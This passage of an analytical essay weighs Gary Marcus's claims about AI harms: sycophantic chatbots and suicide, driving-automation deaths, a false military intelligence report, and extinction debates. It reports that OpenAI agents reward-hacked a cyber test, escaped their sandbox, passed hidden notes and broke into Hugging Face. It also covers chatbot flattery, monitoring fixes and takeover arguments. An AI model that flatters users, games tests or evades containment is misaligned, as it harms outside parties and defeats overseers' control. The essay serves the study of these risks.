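The first part of the families' theory is that companies train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. If users rate reassuring answers above challenging ones often enough, training makes the model more likely to reassure users, including those whose beliefs are false or dangerous. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

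Safeguards also weaken as a conversation grows. The model receives the earlier conversation along with each new message, so after hundreds of messages its next answer depends heavily on the tone and assumptions that have built up. OpenAI conceded in its post of 26 August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages over a long time. The two problems can make each other worse, since a chatbot that flatters its users gives them a reason to keep talking.

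In a 2026 study in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In the team's experiments with about 2,400 people, those who talked to a flattering model about a conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they also trusted that model more. This is good evidence that flattery changes people's judgment and that companies have a commercial reason to keep their models flattering. However, the participants were discussing quarrels, and the effect on someone in a suicidal crisis could be larger, smaller or different in kind.

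Chatbots seem to handle short exchanges about suicide better. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions, 100 times each, after 13 clinicians had rated each question's risk. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions rated most dangerous, but they were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. The researchers asked each question on its own, so they could not have detected safeguards that fail late in a long conversation.

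Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested longer exchanges by running 16 scripted scenarios, each 12 messages long, on eight models. The simulated user became steadily more deluded. The models offered a safety intervention in about 37% of the turns that called for one, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never offered any. These exchanges were still short compared with the months-long ones the families describe, and companies have since replaced most of the models.

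The best evidence from real conversations may be a 2026 study by Jared Moore and colleagues, who analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Declarations of romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. Long conversations may have weakened the safeguards, or such messages may have kept people talking. The sample also excludes people who had long conversations and were not harmed.

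OpenAI says it has largely fixed the problem. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version, and that it stayed above 95% reliable in long conversations. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. But it also wrote the test and decided what counted as passing, which is much of Marcus's objection to self-regulation.

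### What 1.2 million users a week can tell us

In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week. Multiplying by 52 would not give the number of people in a year, because many of them probably return week after week. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare.

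The 1.2 million includes people who were already in distress before they turned to the chatbot, so it does not measure harm the chatbot caused. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 14,000 a week. ChatGPT's weekly users were about a tenth of the world's population. If they died by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, and the chatbot had no effect on any of them, about 1,400 of them would still die each week, and some would leave chat logs that looked damaging in court.

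If, to use invented figures, the chatbot contributed to the death of one in 10,000 of the 1.2 million and prevented the death of three in 10,000, it would contribute to 120 deaths and prevent 360, a net reduction of 240. If the two rates were reversed, there would be a net increase of 240 deaths. OpenAI would report the same 1.2 million in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to compare deaths among similar people who used different versions of the chatbot, or none, which would mean linking private conversations to death records.

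A little evidence suggests that chatbots may also prevent deaths. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 3% of them said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey covered only people who had kept using Replika and couldn't include anyone who had died, so the 3% can't be weighed against the court cases. It still makes it hard to assume that chatbots have prevented no deaths. Even if they prevent more deaths than they cause, a regulator would still care about the 120 deaths in the first example if a better safeguard could have prevented them while still saving the 360.

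### Deaths on the road

Deaths involving automated driving are better documented than those linked to chatbots. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report serious crashes in which an automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. No equivalent rule requires chatbot companies to report users' deaths.

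Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot steer and brake the car, but a person must watch the road. NHTSA closed a long investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently played a part. In October 2025 the agency opened another inquiry, into Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving, citing 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

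Without the number of miles driven, these counts don't show whether the system is more dangerous than an unaided driver. Tesla publishes its own figures for miles per crash, but people use Autopilot largely on highways, where all drivers have fewer crashes per mile. Courts have gone further with Autopilot than with chatbots. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a woman's death in a 2019 crash involving Autopilot and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including punitive damages. If Autopilot counts as AI, a jury had held an AI product partly to blame for a death more than a year before Marcus spoke to Fox.

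Robotaxi operators know exactly how far their cars have driven. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. It also reported 91% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 80% fewer that caused any injury, than human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities. These are the company's own figures, but outsiders can check the crashes against the reports to NHTSA.

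Even 127 million miles is too few to draw firm conclusions from deaths alone. US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2024, so average driving would produce about 1.5 deaths over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 22% chance of recording none. Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by then, and in both another road user ran into the Waymo car. The injury figures are a better guide because injuries are far more common.

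### Lives saved

If robotaxis prevent deaths about as well as they seem to prevent serious injuries, delaying them would lead to more deaths. If they did 1% of American driving, about 33 billion miles a year, and only halved the death rate, they would save about 200 people a year. The lives AI saves count against a regulation only if the regulation would stop AI from saving them. A rule about how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager need not delay robotaxis.

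AI shows similar promise in medicine, though the evidence does not extend to deaths. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists read the scans of half the women with the help of AI, and for the other half two radiologists usually read each scan without it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, which are often more dangerous, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance.

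The trial did not measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer, which would take many more years of follow-up. Finding a tumour earlier saves a life only if treatment works better then than it would have later, and some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm.

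## AI agents and a false intelligence report, July to September 2026

The deaths in those lawsuits followed conversations with chatbots. Attention turned to AI agents in July 2026, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into another company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. The company did not yet know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

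The agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which accounted for most of the activity and which OpenAI says it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the full extent of the models' abilities. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access.

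The agents broke out to look for the test's answers. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in notes they left for one another. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI hosted for them, reached the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

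Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI's training had probably encouraged it. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and earned the reward. Training makes rewarded behavior more likely to recur, and OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and probing became more common over the training runs behind the research model.

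OpenAI's report also describes several warnings in the two months before the break-in:

- Around 26 May, some agents reached the internet through the same software. A team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging notes.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the software to pass notes and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
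- On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents made the software unavailable. The next day staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut down the compromised copy and then fixed the flaws they had found.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI had closed the holes it knew about but kept testing models that were good at finding new ones. According to the report, the managers running incident response did not yet understand the notes between agents.

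Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents ran their own code inside its live dataset service, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator control over a cluster of its machines. Fortune (2026) reported that they took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they also reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face, however, found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped and no sign of tampering with public models. The agents also used four accounts on four other online services, with credentials already visible on the internet. The known harm was therefore the loss of private information and the cost of cleaning up.

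Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, so OpenAI's first announcement was right only in a narrow sense when it credited its own security team with discovering the activity. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July concerned agents inside OpenAI's network, and OpenAI's staff did not find the stolen credentials that tied the two investigations together until 20 July. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If the agents had hacked a company that was less vigilant or kept quiet, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

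Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives pressed OpenAI for details within days, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the investigation was still under way. OpenAI deserves some credit for the technical report that followed, since much of it is embarrassing to the company.

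OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It has since removed the exploited software from the test environment, reduced its research systems' internet access and put riskier code in more strongly isolated machines. It is also extending automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning to training and testing. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

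OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the estimate, and the next incident may look different.

### Google, Anthropic and Meta

Google announced on 18 September that its AI model Gemini had "unknowingly" hacked three companies' systems in May, according to a timeline in Millar's *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (2026). The timeline does not cover what Google had asked the model to do, what the three companies lost or what Google changed afterwards. If the May date is right, Gemini got into other companies' systems about two months before OpenAI's agents did, and the public learned of it four months later. Millar also lists a further disclosure by OpenAI, on 16 September, of safety breaches that its constraints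 should have prevented.

Less is publicly known about the other two companies. Brangham and Norris reported in August that Anthropic and Meta had had "similar events" with their own agents, but gave no dates, tasks or victims, so it is unclear whether the events were comparable to the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's report of 10 September, which Millar also lists, described a separate problem, in which people deliberately got around the company's safeguards for purposes that included cyberattacks and weapons development.

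These disclosures suggest that any count of such incidents made before July would have been too low. They don't show that the incidents were becoming more common, because companies may have started searching their old records only after July, as OpenAI did when it reviewed millions of past training and test runs.

### Marcus's diagnosis

Marcus told PBS on 31 August that AI systems were clearly getting more powerful, partly because developers now have them repeat a task until they get it right. But he put most of the blame on OpenAI, which he said "really screwed up here" by neglecting basic sandboxing and monitoring. His best evidence was a message in which an agent described its attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". He argued that a monitoring system should have flagged a message like that for someone to check.

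OpenAI's report largely supports him on monitoring. The company had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work and given less attention to research tests, and it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Marcus also said OpenAI had warning signs and did nothing about them. That goes too far, given the fixes in early July, but it fairly describes the decision to let the test continue after the June alert.

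Marcus is less persuasive on sandboxing. OpenAI did have a sandbox, and the agents escaped it through flaws that the software's developer hadn't known about. A careful company might have missed those too. But a company testing how well its models find unknown flaws has more reason than most to expect them to find one.

Security experts drew different lessons. Marcus said that cybersecurity companies were laughing at OpenAI online for what he called "amateur hour" mistakes. The experts in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* treated the break-in as a stark warning about AI agents in general. Hugging Face's own analysis supported this broader warning, finding that agents greatly increase the number of routes an attacker can try and how quickly new attempts replace failed ones. The two views are compatible, since poor containment let the agents out, and they were capable enough to do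 so much afterwards. Better containment at OpenAI would not stop criminals from deliberately running similar agents.

Delangue instead argued in OpenAI's announcement that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and that every defender should have broad access to AI. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in openness because its business is sharing models. But it had also used open-source models to investigate the attack before OpenAI knew of its own part in it.

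Marcus's account mostly leaves out training. He told PBS that you can't tell agents not to steal credentials and "have them actually understand that stuff". But the message he had just read out seems to count against this explanation, because the agent had labelled the attack correctly and gone ahead anyway. Being rewarded for cheating during training explains that better than a lack of understanding does. If so, a stronger sandbox would have protected Hugging Face without making the model any safer. OpenAI replies that its customers use its models with extra safeguards, and that these safeguards cut attacks on out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold in a test it devised after the incident.

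Marcus's older proposal for pre-release review would not have covered the research model, because OpenAI never planned to release it. On PBS he proposed evolving industry standards backed by criminal liability, which would fit this case better because they concern how companies run their agents.

### The report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a story about people acting on a model's false answer. It described an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

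Schuler (2026) summarised how this happened in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an article for the shipping news site gCaptain. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. After the report circulated, the military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft had taken off and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

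The analyst had the first chance to catch the mistake, by checking the chatbot's answer against the intelligence it came from. Either nobody made that check or it failed. The second use of AI made the error harder to spot, because readers who see a familiar format tend to assume that someone has already weighed the evidence. Preparations then began before anyone traced the claim to its source.

The final check worked, though it came late. Schuler credits officials, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst. It is hard to say how reliable such a check would be in other cases, because errors that someone catches can become news stories about close calls, while an error that everyone misses may never be identified as an AI error.

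CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode and could not establish what the ship was carrying. One of the four called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The claim about war is a guess about how China would have responded to a boarding.

Schuler reported that neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command answered CNN's request for comment. A few days later, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). IANS added that the material the senators released did not independently establish the failures.

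The military has a serious reason for using AI despite such mistakes. Officials told CNN that it can speed up battlefield decisions and that the United States must not fall behind China. The Pentagon's principles also require its AI systems to be traceable and reliable, with people responsible for how they use them. But CNN reported that different parts of the military use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. Requiring analysts to attach the original evidence to any AI-assisted finding would take little time compared with launching aircraft.

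Marcus responded the same day in a post that covered the ship story, *The real reason Trump is standing behind AI* (Marcus, 2026). He wrote that he had told the Senate in 2023 that inaccurate information from AI might lead to an accidental war, and added, "We may not get as lucky next time." In a 2023 interview, he had described a similar escalation that began with someone deliberately using AI to manipulate markets. The ship case is good evidence that an accidental error can start the same sort of escalation, but it is weaker support for his case for regulating AI companies. A safety review of the chatbot might have found that it sometimes gives false answers, which the military presumably knew already.

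### Danger to life

Neither the break-in at Hugging Face nor the ship incident appears to have physically hurt anyone.

The break-in could have killed someone only if the agents had reached a system on which lives depend, such as a hospital's, and disrupted it or altered its data. That was unlikely because the agents were looking for test answers and mostly copied information. But agents can also cause disruption unintentionally, as they did on 4 July, when their activity made OpenAI's software unavailable. A similar outage in a hospital's record system could delay treatment, although a patient would probably die only if the hospital's backup procedures also failed.

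The ship incident came much closer. If the last check had failed or come somewhat later, armed Americans would have boarded a Chinese ship during a war. The crew might well have let them search it peacefully. Deaths would still have required someone to use force, and a wider war would have required further decisions in Washington and Beijing.

Deliberate use may be more dangerous than either kind of accident. Schuler also reported that an Iran-linked actor had used Anthropic's Claude models to compile targeting material on American naval forces, including ways to track ships. Anthropic said it had disrupted the operation. The material could have killed people only if someone had used it in an attack that got through the ships' defences.

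The senators' letter also raised an American missile strike earlier in 2026 that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people. The senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. But Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans instead. The Decoder reported that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI for analysing drone footage, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

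Both accounts could be partly right, because AI can make human checks worse by giving people more to check. Suppose a hypothetical team has 100 hours a day to verify targets. With 20 targets a day, it can spend five hours on each. If software raises the number to 1,000, the team has six minutes for each, and someone may miss a note that a building is a school.

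## Why Marcus blames unreliability and rejects forecasts of extinction

On 8 September 2026, eight days after Marcus discussed the Hugging Face break-in on PBS, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduced a post in which Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person, and a self-improving system would help build its successors. Coxon's post had 169 million views within a week.

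Coxon's complaint was narrower than many headlines implied. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, rather than fake. He also said that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

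Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon within hours. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger also described current risks as low. His estimate therefore concerns systems that don't exist yet.

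Researchers had resigned over safety before, but had drawn little attention. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thought news of this resignation spread because outsiders were already uneasy about the summer's break-in and OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also argued that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds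 of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian countries. Amodei did not want training to stop. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when Marcus signed the pause letter, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

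Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes harm more likely but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company could benefit from a slowdown that also binds its rivals. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but it doesn't show that Amodei was wrong about the danger.

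### Catastrophe without extinction

Marcus's first reaction to Coxon was mixed. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying that Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon, but had given a "disconcerting (and plausible)" account of how people at the two companies think. In his post of 10 September, Marcus defended Coxon against people who belittled his experience, noting that Coxon had worked on a technical team at OpenAI for more than two years. That made Coxon a good witness to what his colleagues believed, though not an expert on whether a machine could wipe out humanity.

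Marcus summarized his view as "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high", using researchers' slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He argued that people are too widely spread, varied and resilient for machines to kill them all, and that they would fight back and survive, though with casualties. He feared other catastrophes: pathogens designed with AI, wars that AI-generated disinformation starts or escalates, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. This list is probably the best guide to the deaths he had in mind on Fox less than four weeks later.

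Marcus blamed the trouble on machines that were too unreliable to trust, rather than "too smart", and on people who were rapidly giving them more power anyway. He therefore wanted companies to stop building, or at least deploying, "incorrigible AI", by which he meant AI that people cannot trust or align, and to stop giving it access to the internet. (Alignment researchers use "corrigible" more narrowly, for a system that lets people correct it or shut it down.) He wanted the pause to last only until the companies could make their systems trustworthy, and saw no reason for a permanent ban, even on superintelligence.

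Since Marcus no longer expected the government to impose a pause, he called for a public boycott of generative AI. His main evidence was Hubinger's post, even though he thinks Hubinger's forecast is wrong. A person who believes a gun is loaded and pulls the trigger anyway is reckless even if the gun turns out to be empty. Similarly, what Hubinger and others at these companies believe is relevant to whether the public should trust them, whether or not their forecasts are accurate.

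The boycott is the weakest of his proposals. Someone who gives up a useful product loses its benefits, while the company hardly notices and may even save money if that person was using a free chatbot. A boycott by large business customers would hurt the company much more, but those customers compete with one another, so they have the same reason not to stop as the AI companies do.

Marcus expected people to object that China would carry on regardless, and he answered that it was time to make a deal with China. He also quoted the writer Derek Thompson, who thought that companies using this argument should be very sure that China would build the dangerous thing. Thompson's point is good, because China's government has its own reasons to fear a system it can't control. A deal would still need some way to check that both sides were keeping it. Amodei raised this difficulty, but Marcus said little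 about it.

### The case for taking extinction seriously

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known case for extinction in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's main claim is that people would, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they built. Roughly, the argument is that companies grow their models by training instead of designing them piece by piece, so a model can end up with aims that nobody chose. A superintelligent system with such aims would want resources and would not want anyone to switch it off. It could kill people without hating them, as long as it wanted things incompatible with their survival and was able to defeat them.

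Marcus thought the book worked as a call to take AI risk seriously but gave a weak account of how everyone would die. He also wrote that he had never seen anyone from that camp address the question with "nuance and sophistication". That is too harsh, because some people in it have discussed the question in detail and disagree with one another.

*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts much of Marcus's premise, including that many people would probably survive even a nuclear war. But a nuclear war ends, and nobody directs the fallout towards the survivors, whereas an AI that had taken control could keep attacking them. It might also kill people without trying to. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter argued that an AI expanding its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. Living on every continent protects humans from local disasters,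 but it would help little if the whole planet became too hot or polluted to live on.

The same commenter nevertheless put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50% than 99%. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources available to it, so even a slight preference for keeping people alive might save them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests why a slight preference might not be enough. Preserving the Earth might take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, but an impatient AI might count a month's delay as a loss of more than a millionth of them, over a thousand times as much.

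All these estimates assume that a takeover has already happened. Marcus also doubts that one will happen soon, because he doesn't think machines are trying to take over or are about to start. The summer's agents were looking for test answers, so their behavior doesn't refute him. But along the way they acquired credentials and control of other people's computers. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about this pattern, in which a system seeks power because power is useful for some ordinary goal.

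Nobody has a good way to estimate the risk of extinction. Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, asked where the insiders' probabilities came from and compared them to a late-night dormitory conversation. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, and people who think the risk is high are more likely to take jobs like Hubinger's. But Marcus's "low" is also a personal judgment, and he did not say how low. Even at a chance of one in 1,000, a hundredth of Hubinger's figure, the expected loss would be about eight million lives. To dismiss extinction as a concern for policy, Marcus would need to argue for a much lower probability than that, or explain why governments should ignore probabilities that rest on so little evidence.

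Some critics went further than Marcus. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, called extinction by software a completely unsubstantiated claim and thought the real problem was that American regulators no longer function. He took Coxon to be predicting that software would gain full human-level awareness. The argument that AI could cause extinction doesn't require this, because a system can pursue a goal effectively whether or not it is aware. The security experts interviewed by Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, were closer to Marcus, and argued that the incidents already on record justified tighter oversight but not panic.

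Marcus also accused the people he called "Doomers" of making the problem worse. Every time they warn that AI will kill everyone, he wrote, investors put in billions more. His claim has some support, since fear of badly built AI helped to motivate the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But investors also had more ordinary reasons, such as fast-growing revenue, and he offered no evidence about what they would have done without the warnings. Even if the warnings did enrich the companies, they could still be true. On the book's website, *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* quotes praise from people who work in national security. One of them, the retired general Jack Shanahan, doubted that AI was leading towards human extinction but conceded that this might be "a failure of imagination on my part". Publishers choose the endorsements they print, so this praise shows only that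 talk of extinction does not put off every serious reader.

### How small errors add up

Marcus often illustrates unreliability with a biography of him in which ChatGPT gave him a pet chicken called Henrietta, though he has never owned a chicken, according to Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI’s moral and technical shortcomings*. That error is harmless in a biography, but an agent that takes many steps has many chances to make such a mistake, and a later step may depend on it.

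If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its probability of completing *n* steps without an error is *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, it gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time. At 99.9% the figure is about 90%, and at 99.99% about 99%. An improvement too small for most users to notice in a single answer can therefore make an agent usable for long tasks. For the same reason, an agent that looks nearly perfect in a short demonstration may fail most of the time on a long job.

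The simple formula assumes that one error ruins the task, but an agent can often recover by running its code, seeing that it fails and trying again. If the agent catches and repairs nine errors out of ten before they do any damage, then 99% reliability per step is equivalent to 99.9%, and the agent succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 37%. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), agents could already automate software tasks lasting hours in 2025. Error correction is presumably much of the reason. It does not help with steps that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or publishing someone's medical records.

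Errors are also rarely independent. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth, a kind it handles badly. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, yet it completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks perfectly. This helps the average user but hurts anyone whose task is of the kind the agent handles badly, particularly if nobody knows in advance which kind that is.

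Clustering also makes errors harder to catch. If three models each give a wrong answer 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be wrong only about three times in 10,000. But models trained on similar data tend to get the same questions wrong, and a vote can't catch a mistake that all three make.

The same arithmetic applies when a person asks a chatbot several questions and needs every answer to be right. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it answers five questions correctly only about 86% of the time. Marcus's complaint rests on this gap between doing very well on any single answer and being reliable enough for someone who depends on all of them.

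Marcus's proposed solution is less convincing. He wants companies either to make language models reliable or to return to deterministic AI, which always gives the same output for the same input. He argued that no search engine or route planner had ever unexpectedly hacked a website. That is true, but those programs had no means of hacking one. A deterministic program that does have the means can also cause harm nobody intended. In 1988 the Morris worm, a short program that a graduate student wrote, spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. Software can also make a language model almost deterministic by always picking the most probable next word, but the model would then give the same wrong answer every time. Marcus seems to want a system whose rules people can inspect and whose actions have firm limits, and determinism alone doesn't provide either of those.

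Unreliability also does not explain everything that went wrong over the summer. An agent can fail because it makes mistakes or because it competently does something nobody wanted. Marcus's term covers both, since neither agent consistently does what it should, but they need different remedies. Making fewer mistakes per step would make a confused agent safer, but it would only have helped an agent that was willing to break into another company for test answers to get further.

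### Why a proof checker makes such a difference

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with the help of AI, followed in November. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Such work may seem impossible for systems this unreliable, since one false step can ruin a proof hundreds of steps long.

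An unreliable model can still produce dependable mathematics, partly because mathematicians can check a proof. In a language such as Lean, a person or a model writes out every step so that it follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. A small program then tests each step and rejects the proof if any of them fails. The check works the same way wherever the proof came from and however many failed attempts preceded it. If a model has only a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on any one attempt, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts is correct is more than 99%, and the checker will pick it out.

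Even in mathematics, a checker can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in. A person still has to make sure that statement is the one they meant.

A conversation with a distressed teenager has no such checker. Nobody can formally define a good reply, and a bad one may only be recognized after it causes harm. Many of an agent's actions have no such checker either. OpenAI's models learned to cheat because a test can show that software works, but not whether the agent stole the answer. Failed attempts in mathematics also use up only computing time, whereas a hospital can't let an agent give a patient 500 different doses and keep the one that works.

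Some partial checks exist. Pharmacy software can reject a dose above a fixed maximum, and an operating system can deny an agent access to a file whatever reason the agent generates. These limits work best when the forbidden action is easy to define.

Marcus could cite the mathematics as support for neurosymbolic AI, which he has long advocated. This approach combines neural networks like today's models with the explicit rules of traditional software, and a model that proposes proofs for Lean to check fits that description. But the model supplied the ideas, which he had thought such models could not produce.

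### Marcus's forecasting record

In 2022 Marcus published an article called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", about the method behind today's AI models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, many people took it as a refutation. In an interview with Marcus from around late 2024, Freethink defended him, saying he had meant a wall in particular abilities, including planning, reasoning, reliability and telling facts from misinformation. Marcus said in the interview that "none of those problems have been solved" and that nothing was much better than GPT-4.

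Marcus's doubts about language models' reasoning have held up badly. Freethink listed inference, mathematics and novel problems among the models' difficulties, noting that some solved the well-known river-crossing puzzle but produced nonsense when someone changed a detail. That was a fair description of many models then. Two years later, models were settling mathematical questions that had defeated people for decades, which they could not have done by repeating solutions from their training data, because there were none. The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) reported his judgment that generative AI was too flawed to be transformative. That judgment now looks wrong, at least for mathematics and programming.

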